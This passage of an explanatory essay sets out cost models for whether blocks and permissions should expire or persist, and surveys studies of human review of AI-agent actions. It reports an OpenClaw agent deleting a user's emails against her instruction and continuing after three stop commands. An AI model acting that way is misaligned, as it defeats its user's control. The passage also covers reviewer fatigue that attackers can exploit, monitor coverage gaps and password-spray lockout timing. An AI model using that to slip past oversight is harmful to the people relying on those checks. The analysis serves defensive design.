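Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing data, had a worse lapse state. When the credentials of some of its machines expired, automatic repair software began replacing those machines. No new ones were available, so the replacement stopped halfway and left the databases in a "modifying" state, unable to answer queries. AWS finished restoring them more than a day after it had repaired the original fault. The expiry had triggered a second task that needed the same failing system, so it would have been safer to check for a replacement before taking the old machine out of use.

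Many permissions can also end at once because someone revokes them. In July 2026, the certificate authority Harica had to revoke all the web certificates it had issued over a month because they contained an entry that its own policy did not allow. RWTH Aachen (2026), a German university, told its server operators to replace theirs within days. In October, GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates over policy errors, which affected some government websites in Gibraltar (Ahmed, 2026). Neither batch had reached its end date, but as with a mass expiry, all the owners needed renewals in the same week.

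### Waiting until a lock opens

Many company networks lock an account after several wrong passwords. They reset the count of failed attempts after a set time so that people aren't locked out for old typing mistakes. DomainPasswordSpray, a free tool for security testers, looks up this reset time on a Windows network and waits that long between rounds of guesses.

Suppose a network locks an account after five failures within 30 minutes. An attacker who makes four guesses and then waits half an hour can make 192 guesses a day against every account without locking any of them. This is dangerous only if somebody chose a weak password such as "Summer2026".

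A permanent lock would create a worse problem. Anyone who knew the employees' usernames could type five wrong passwords for each and shut out the whole company until an administrator unlocked the accounts. An attacker can exploit either default, but a lock that expires is probably the better choice here because it still slows password guessing.

A temporary block gives less protection when the intruder needs only one opening. At the US chemicals company that Darktrace described, the malicious download came long after the first restriction had ended, though it is unclear whether the intruder knew about the limit. A company can make blocks harder to wait out by randomly varying how long they last, but an intruder who has a month can keep trying.

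### An expiry that nobody set

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Fortune (2026) quotes her account of watching it "speedrun deleting" her inbox instead.

The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was too large for the model's working memory, which triggered *compaction*, a step that replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter version. According to her post, reproduced on the software developer Willison's blog, the agent lost her instruction during this step. Screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept running commands.

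Compaction is the most likely cause, but the evidence for it is Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she said she might have missed something. It is also unclear how much email she lost, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent attempted to delete messages.

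Yue's instruction restricted the agent, and she had every reason to expect the restriction to last until she lifted it. It lasted only until the conversation filled up and was compacted, which explains why a test on a small inbox revealed no problem. A dependable restriction would be set outside the conversation. If Yue had given the agent an email login that could read and label messages but not delete them, compaction could not have removed that limit.

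### The code that Knight Capital kept

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split large customer orders into small ones and sent them to the market. In 2003 the firm stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened next.

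Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. This made no difference for seven years because nothing activated the old code.

In July 2012, Knight installed new software for a program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

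When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the trouble started, engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too and made the losses worse. Returning to an earlier configuration when an action expires is usually sensible, but it is only safe if that configuration still works.

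An enforced end date on the old code would have prevented all this. So would having a second person check the installation, which the SEC suggests and which takes much less effort. A forgotten permission or rule often does nothing for years and then becomes dangerous because somebody changes something else, so a long period without harm is weak evidence that it is safe to keep.

### Switches, firewall rules and accounts

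Software companies use switches like Knight's, called *feature flags*, to turn a new function on for some users and off for others. Many of these switches are supposed to be temporary. Hoyos and colleagues (2021) traced feature flags through 12 open-source Python projects and found that developers removed three-quarters of them within 49 weeks. Only some of the remaining flags were meant to be permanent.

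Uber made removal easier with a program called Piranha, which writes the code change needed to delete an outdated switch and sends it to the person who created the switch. Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha produced changes for 1,381 switches, about 17 percent of the total. Developers dealt with 88 percent of the changes it proposed. The switches still persisted by default, but removing one took a short review instead of an afternoon's work. That suggests people often leave unwanted things in place because removing them is tedious.

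Firewall rules are harder to study, partly because companies keep them secret. The security standard for businesses that handle payment cards requires them to review their rules at least every six months. If a company reviews its rules only that often, a rule needed for one afternoon stays in place for about three months on average, assuming the review catches it.

An automated program can also outlast the person who set it up. If it runs under an employee's login, it may stop abruptly when the company closes the account, perhaps halfway through a job. Companies often avoid this by giving programs their own accounts, which stay open when employees leave. Microsoft uses the term "orphaned flows" for Power Automate automations that no longer have a valid owner. An AI agent with its own account and a nightly schedule could easily end up without a valid owner too.

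Accounts that stay active after an employee leaves are a security risk. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that an intruder had entered a state government's network through a former employee's account, which still had administrator rights. An expiry date would not have disrupted any legitimate use, since the only person entitled to use the account had left.

### A rule for the silent case

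If nobody confirms or cancels an action, letting it persist risks keeping a wrong action in place, while letting it expire risks ending a right one. The rule below compares these risks, but it is a simple model and not an established result.

Let $p$ be the chance that an unconfirmed action is wrong, $H$ the harm of leaving a wrong one in force, and $G$ the harm of dropping a right one. Persistence then costs $pH$ on average, and expiry costs $(1-p)G$. Expiry is better if

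$$pH > (1-p)\,G$$

Say that a wrong block costs $1,000 in lost business if it stays, and that lifting a right one leads to $100 in damage. If 5 percent of unconfirmed blocks are wrong, persistence costs $50 per block and expiry $95, so persistence is better. If 15 percent are wrong, persistence costs $150 and expiry $85, so expiry is better. The two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+H} = \frac{100}{1{,}100} \approx 9\%$$

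Few companies know their own $p$. Nawrocki and colleagues (2019) studied about 34,000 cases of *blackholing*, an emergency measure in which networks discard all traffic to an address that is under attack, at a large European exchange point. They found signs of an attack in only a third. Operators may have had other reasons for the rest, but a company that assumes nearly all of its blocks are justified should probably check.

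The value of $p$ also depends on which actions people leave unanswered. If 10 of 100 blocks are wrong and analysts review a random half, on average 10 percent of the other half will be wrong. But analysts may start with the most alarming cases, which are mostly justified. If they confirm 60 of the 90 right blocks and lift 2 of the 10 wrong ones, 8 of the remaining 38 are wrong, or 21 percent, so an unanswered block is then more likely to be wrong than the average block.

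A justified block can become unnecessary, for example when the supplier cleans its server. Suppose 5 percent of blocks are unnecessary at the start, and each day 1 percent of the justified ones become unnecessary. The share of unnecessary blocks passes 9 percent between the fourth and fifth day, so with the same $H$ and $G$ as before, a block should persist for about four days and then expire. The rule can thus help set how long a block lasts as well as choose a default, although $H$ and $G$ may also change over time.

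The rule assumes that an expired action stays expired. If the agent can restart the timer by adding the same block again, the comparison no longer holds.

### A customer and an infected machine

An online payment company has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are fraudsters. Its software blocks 90 of the fraudsters, but also 0.5 percent of the honest customers, or about 500 people. About 85 percent of the 590 blocked accounts belong to honest customers, even though the software is right about nearly every customer. This happens whenever a detector looks for something rare.

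Suppose a wrongful block costs an honest customer $200, and an unblocked fraudster takes $500 before the company notices. Letting blocks persist would cost about $169 per blocked account, and letting them expire would cost about $76, so they should expire.

A good complaints system can reverse this result. If four out of five honest customers get their accounts back by complaining, 100 honest customers remain blocked alongside the 90 fraudsters, and $p$ falls to 53 percent. Persistence now costs about $105 per remaining account and expiry about $237. But those 100 customers are the ones who couldn't complain or didn't know how, and the rule measures only total harm, not who bears it. A company that doesn't want to put the whole burden on them has a reason to let the blocks expire anyway.

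Suppose security software disconnects a laptop because it contains a file identical to known malware. Such a match is rarely wrong, so assume $p$ is 2 percent. If the match is wrong and the laptop stays disconnected, an employee works on a spare for a few days, which costs perhaps $500. If the match is right and the laptop reconnects, the malware can spread to the whole company and cause $100,000 in damage. On average, persistence costs $10 and expiry costs $98,000.

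The laptop's quarantine is also less likely to become unnecessary with time. A customer whose account was stolen may have changed the password by the next day, but malware stays on the laptop until someone removes it. A quarantine should therefore persist for most office computers. $H$ would be much larger if the disconnected machine controlled a hospital's drug supply, and a person needs to look quickly at any machine that others depend on, under either default.

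### Warnings, staggered terms and partial lapse states

A warning before the term ends gives people a chance to renew the actions worth keeping. For the blocks where $p$ is 5 percent, $H$ is $1,000 and $G$ is $100, expiry costs $95 and persistence costs $50. If a warning leads staff to renew half of the justified blocks, the cost of expiry falls to $47.50, slightly less than the cost of persistence.

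But a company can also send reminders under a persistence default. If the reminders lead staff to lift half of the wrong blocks, persistence costs only $25 and is again the better default. Warnings favor expiry only if people recognize justified blocks more easily than mistaken ones. They don't help if nobody acts on them, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

Staggered terms help when many actions begin together. Suppose a security agent blocks 600 addresses within ten minutes, each for 24 hours. The next day, all 600 blocks end within ten minutes, and if the alarm was real, the full attack can resume immediately. If the agent instead gives each block a random term between 18 and 30 hours, about 50 end each hour. If the attack resumes from the first few addresses unblocked, the company can extend the remaining blocks, and if nothing happens, it can lift them early. Similarly, O2 restored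 its data services gradually because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network again.

A partial lapse state can be better than either full expiry or persistence. When the block on the supplier ends, the firewall could allow only stock updates. Assume that this reduces the harm of a wrong block from $1,000 to $100, because the updates were most of what the supplier needed. Assume also that it reduces the harm of lifting a justified block from $100 to $30, because an intruder can do less through a narrow connection. The average costs per block are then:

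| Chance that the block is wrong | Block persists | Block ends completely | Only stock updates resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $95 | $33.50 |
| 15% | $150 | $85 | $40.50 |

The partial state is the cheapest in both rows, so the company can choose it without knowing $p$ precisely. This holds only if the connection is as narrow as it seems. If an intruder can do the full $100 of damage through the stock updates, the partial state costs $100 in both rows, which is more than ending the block completely.

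## How much human attention does renewal take, and what does it catch?

A partial lapse state limits the damage when nobody reviews a block. A company can also try to make sure that somebody does, but this takes staff time. If a security agent has $N$ live actions, each review takes $r$ minutes and each term lasts $T$ days, renewal takes

$$\frac{N\,r}{T}\ \text{minutes a day}$$

If each of 400 blocks takes three minutes to renew, a seven-day term requires about 171 minutes of work a day, which one analyst can manage. A one-day term requires 20 hours a day, or two and a half analysts working full time on renewals.

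The number of live blocks also depends on how readily analysts renew them. The average block goes through ten reviews before it ends if analysts renew 90 percent at each review, and two if they renew half. An agent that adds 20 blocks a day would eventually cause 200 reviews a day at the higher renewal rate and 40 at the lower one.

### A simple model of the best term

The formula for file server leases balanced messages against delay. Human reviews require balancing staff time against the harm that wrong actions do before anyone finds them.

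Suppose a justified block becomes wrong with probability $\lambda$ each day, for example because the supplier has cleaned its server. A wrong block costs $h$ dollars a day and a review costs $c$ dollars. Assume for now that the analyst reviews every block on time and always recognizes a wrong one. If $\lambda T$ is small, a block becomes wrong during a term with a probability of about $\lambda T$, and then stays wrong for half the term on average. The harm is therefore $h\lambda T^2/2$ per term, or $h\lambda T/2$ per day. With one review per term, the total cost per block per day is

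$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{h\lambda T}{2}$$

The cost is lowest where its derivative, $-c/T^2 + h\lambda/2$, equals zero:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\lambda}}$$

If a review costs $3, a wrong block costs $6 a day, and 2 percent of justified blocks become wrong each day, the best term is about seven days. The company can use rough estimates of these numbers, because a term half as long or twice as long raises the total cost by only a quarter.

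Analysts also miss things. If a review catches a wrong block only with probability $q$, the block survives $1/q - 1$ reviews on average, and each one adds a whole term. It then stays wrong for $T(1/q - 1/2)$ days instead of $T/2$, so the best term becomes

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{h\lambda\,(1/q - 1/2)}}$$

At $q = 0.5$, this is about four days, and reviewing 400 blocks takes almost five hours a day.

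Shortening the term can backfire. The formula holds $q$ fixed, but an analyst with more reviews to do may check each one less carefully, which lowers $q$. With a seven-day term and $q = 0.5$, a wrong block lasts 10.5 days on average. If the company halves the term to 3.5 days and the extra work reduces $q$ to 0.25, the average rises to about 12 days, despite twice as many reviews. Halving the term helps only if $q$ stays above about 0.29.

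Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar problem with 125 actions by coding agents. A filter sent riskier actions to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The reviewer's reliability then fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to 20 percent. The best filter setting sent 64 percent of the actions for review and let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent for review.

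An attacker could also exploit the fatigue. When the filter sent most routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40 percent of the time. When it sent about a quarter of routine actions, the same attack never worked. These results depend on the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and real reviewers may tire faster or slower.

### How often people catch a bad action

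Anthropic has published the largest test so far of how well people review an agent's actions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why, in August, the company replaced most permission prompts with an automated check for users on its individual and Team plans. Users had been approving 97 percent of the prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests they review plans more carefully than commands. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

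To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew that they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

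Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of this decline may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who click quickly get there sooner.

The gap between people and the automated check is far too large to be due to chance, but people may be more careful at work than the testers were in the trial. The testers weren't protecting their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the 89 percent figure does not measure how many harmless commands the check would have blocked.

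Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model identified serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The difference supports the trial's findings, but users who chose the automated check may have differed in other ways.

Three smaller experiments found higher detection rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke a restriction the user had set earlier, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file built from data the user wanted kept private. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people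 from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 11 minutes on average. Some actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden fault.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
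|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in code | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | A request that broke a restriction | 6 requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action beyond the task | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |

The experiments differ in many ways, but their results probably vary partly because bad actions were more common in some than in others. People who find a problem in every second or third request have good reason to keep looking. If 5 or 10 percent of an agent's blocks are wrong, the analyst sees problems less often than in the smaller experiments but probably more often than in Anthropic's. None of the four experiments tested renewals, so these figures give only a plausible range for $q$.

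Estimates based on fast reviews understate how much attention short terms require. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds per decision with the plain prompt. At that speed, an analyst could review all 400 blocks in under two hours, so even a one-day term would seem practical. But the volunteers who worked at that speed approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests.

Reviewers often can't tell when they have missed something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed a hidden fault still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. So asking an analyst how sure they are of a renewal would add little.

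Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

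Even careful developers skip some checks on agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents skipped close review more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

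### People who leave the default alone

An analyst may also not answer, and then the default applies. Research on other subjects shows that defaults can have large effects. In a 2001 study of a US company's retirement plan, Madrian and Shea found that 86 percent of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49 percent of similar employees who had to sign up. Both groups could change their status at any time.

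Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed to donate when the default was not to be a donor, 82 percent stayed donors when the default was to be one, and 79 percent agreed when they had to choose without a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) reviewed 58 experiments and found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, though its size varied widely and some defaults had no effect.

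A company that switches from persistence to expiry will therefore probably lose many blocks, both right and wrong, that nobody would have lifted. But if the renewal screen opens with every box already ticked, a hurried analyst will probably renew everything. If analysts approved renewals at the 97 percent rate that Anthropic reports for prompts, a block with a seven-day term would last 33 weeks on average, and the expiry default would work much like persistence.

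People may also postpone a decision when they have the chance to settle it in advance. Yan let 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81 percent of their rules were "ask". When the assistant later asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond its task, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve every action. Overall, the participants who set rules blocked only about 40 percent of such actions. The comparison is imperfect because Yan didn't assign all participants to this group at random, and their rules determined which prompts they saw.

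### Which remedies have evidence?

The strongest evidence is for having a second model do the review. Anthropic ran its own trial of an automated check and also had the safety company Apollo Research test it with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed, including ones Anthropic had not seen, fell from 12 to 7 percent. OpenAI says a similar review in its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. This kind of review therefore saves a lot of human attention, but the tests concern commands that a model can judge from the session alone. To judge whether a supplier's server is clean, the model would also need the firewall's records and perhaps an answer from the supplier.

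A model that only flags problems may achieve less. In one of Yan's groups, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task, yet participants approved these seven 46 percent of the time. Some probably seemed helpful, since 84 percent of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But if a person can easily overrule the model, a renewal system will keep many of the blocks that the model correctly questioned.

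The model of the best term implies that riskier blocks should have shorter terms. Suppose a wrong block costs $42 a day for 40 important suppliers and $2 a day for the other 360, an average of $6. The best terms are then about 2.7 days for the important suppliers and 12 days for the rest. Compared with a single term for all 400, this reduces review time from about 170 minutes a day to 133 and total cost by 22 percent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to human reviewers.

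Fewer reviews don't necessarily make people more careful. Participants in Yan's study who saw 10 prompts caught slightly less than those who saw 18. Eleven minutes may be too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

Better information also helps. Hossain and colleagues compared the plain prompt with a screen that showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and the earlier events that made it a problem. Unsafe approvals fell from 55 to 24 percent, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all, since a simple chronological list of events reduced unsafe approvals to 33 percent. The study was exploratory, with 20 people per screen.

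If a review already takes three minutes, another 17 seconds is little extra time for such an improvement. With the earlier costs, raising $q$ from 0.45 to 0.76 lengthens the best term from about four days to almost six.

Another remedy is to require a written reason, which none of these experiments tested. An analyst can type "still needed" 57 times a day without opening a file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a stricter version in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. This would at least show how often the two disagree, and a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is probably not checking its recommendations.

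Batching saves time when many blocks have the same cause. If one faulty detection rule produced 60 of the 400 blocks, an analyst can investigate it once and lift all 60. But a single "renew all" button invites automatic approval, as Britain's annual list of expiring laws did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than all at the end. That preference is a reason to use smaller batches, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

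With random deep checks, the analyst examines a few blocks thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them. The 171 minutes a day spent on 57 short reviews would be enough for 17 reviews of ten minutes each. If a short review catches 13.6 percent of wrong blocks, a long one has to catch more than 45 percent to find as many. Programmers who fixed a hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. But the longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that spending more time improves detection.

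Several proposals would plant known mistakes among the items that people review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the ones they miss as direct evidence that their judgment is declining. Anthropic's trial used essentially the same method. Measuring the catch rate precisely requires many planted mistakes. If an analyst catches 5 out of 20, the true rate could be between about 9 and 49 percent.

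Planted mistakes may not keep people alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 50 percent of hidden faults right after the agent had failed visibly, but only 9 percent when one correct task came in between. The 9 percent figure comes from 11 tasks by six people. Across the whole study, programmers were no better at finding hidden faults after a visible failure than before one.

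There is a sound reason to assign a different person to each renewal, but the practice has not been tested directly. The formula with $q$ assumes that each review is a fresh chance to find the mistake. If the same analyst overlooks it for the same reason every week, the block may never end. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers because reviewers approved a larger share of agents' code as they gained experience reviewing it. But rotation can replace an expert with a novice. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden faults, while advanced programmers resolved 57 percent.

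### Audits and appeals under persistence

Under a persistence default, blocks stay in place without renewal, so the company can decide how much time to spend checking them. It can audit a sample and answer complaints from the people it has blocked. The formula for the best term also gives the best interval between audits, because it depends on how much time a check takes and how much harm a wrong block does, which are the same under both defaults.

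The two defaults differ, however, in what happens when a review is missed. If the only analyst is ill for a week, all 400 blocks with a seven-day term end, including any that keep out an intruder. Under persistence they all stay, and about 50 justified blocks become wrong during that week, at the earlier rate of 2 percent a day. An expiry default therefore needs a substitute for the analyst, while an audit under persistence can usually wait.

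Complaints reveal some wrong blocks without a search. At 2 percent a day, about eight of the 400 blocks become wrong each day. If suppliers promptly report six of these, that leaves two for audits to find, and the best interval between audits doubles to two weeks. Audits then take about 85 minutes a day. Handling the complaints takes another hour, at ten minutes each, so the total falls only from 171 to about 145 minutes. Complaints can reduce the work under expiry too, but they don't help with permissions, since nobody complains that an agent is allowed to do too much.

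Audits also need records, and Wu and colleagues found that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Companies with extensive records may not have enough people to read them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 people working full time.

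Checking only the records that automated monitors flag can't reveal what the monitors miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling unflagged cases as well, which doesn't require a person to review every action. If an analyst thoroughly checks 100 randomly chosen blocks and finds none wrong, the true share of wrong blocks is probably below 3 percent. At ten minutes each, these checks take about 17 hours, less time than renewing all 400 blocks once, which a one-day term would require every day.
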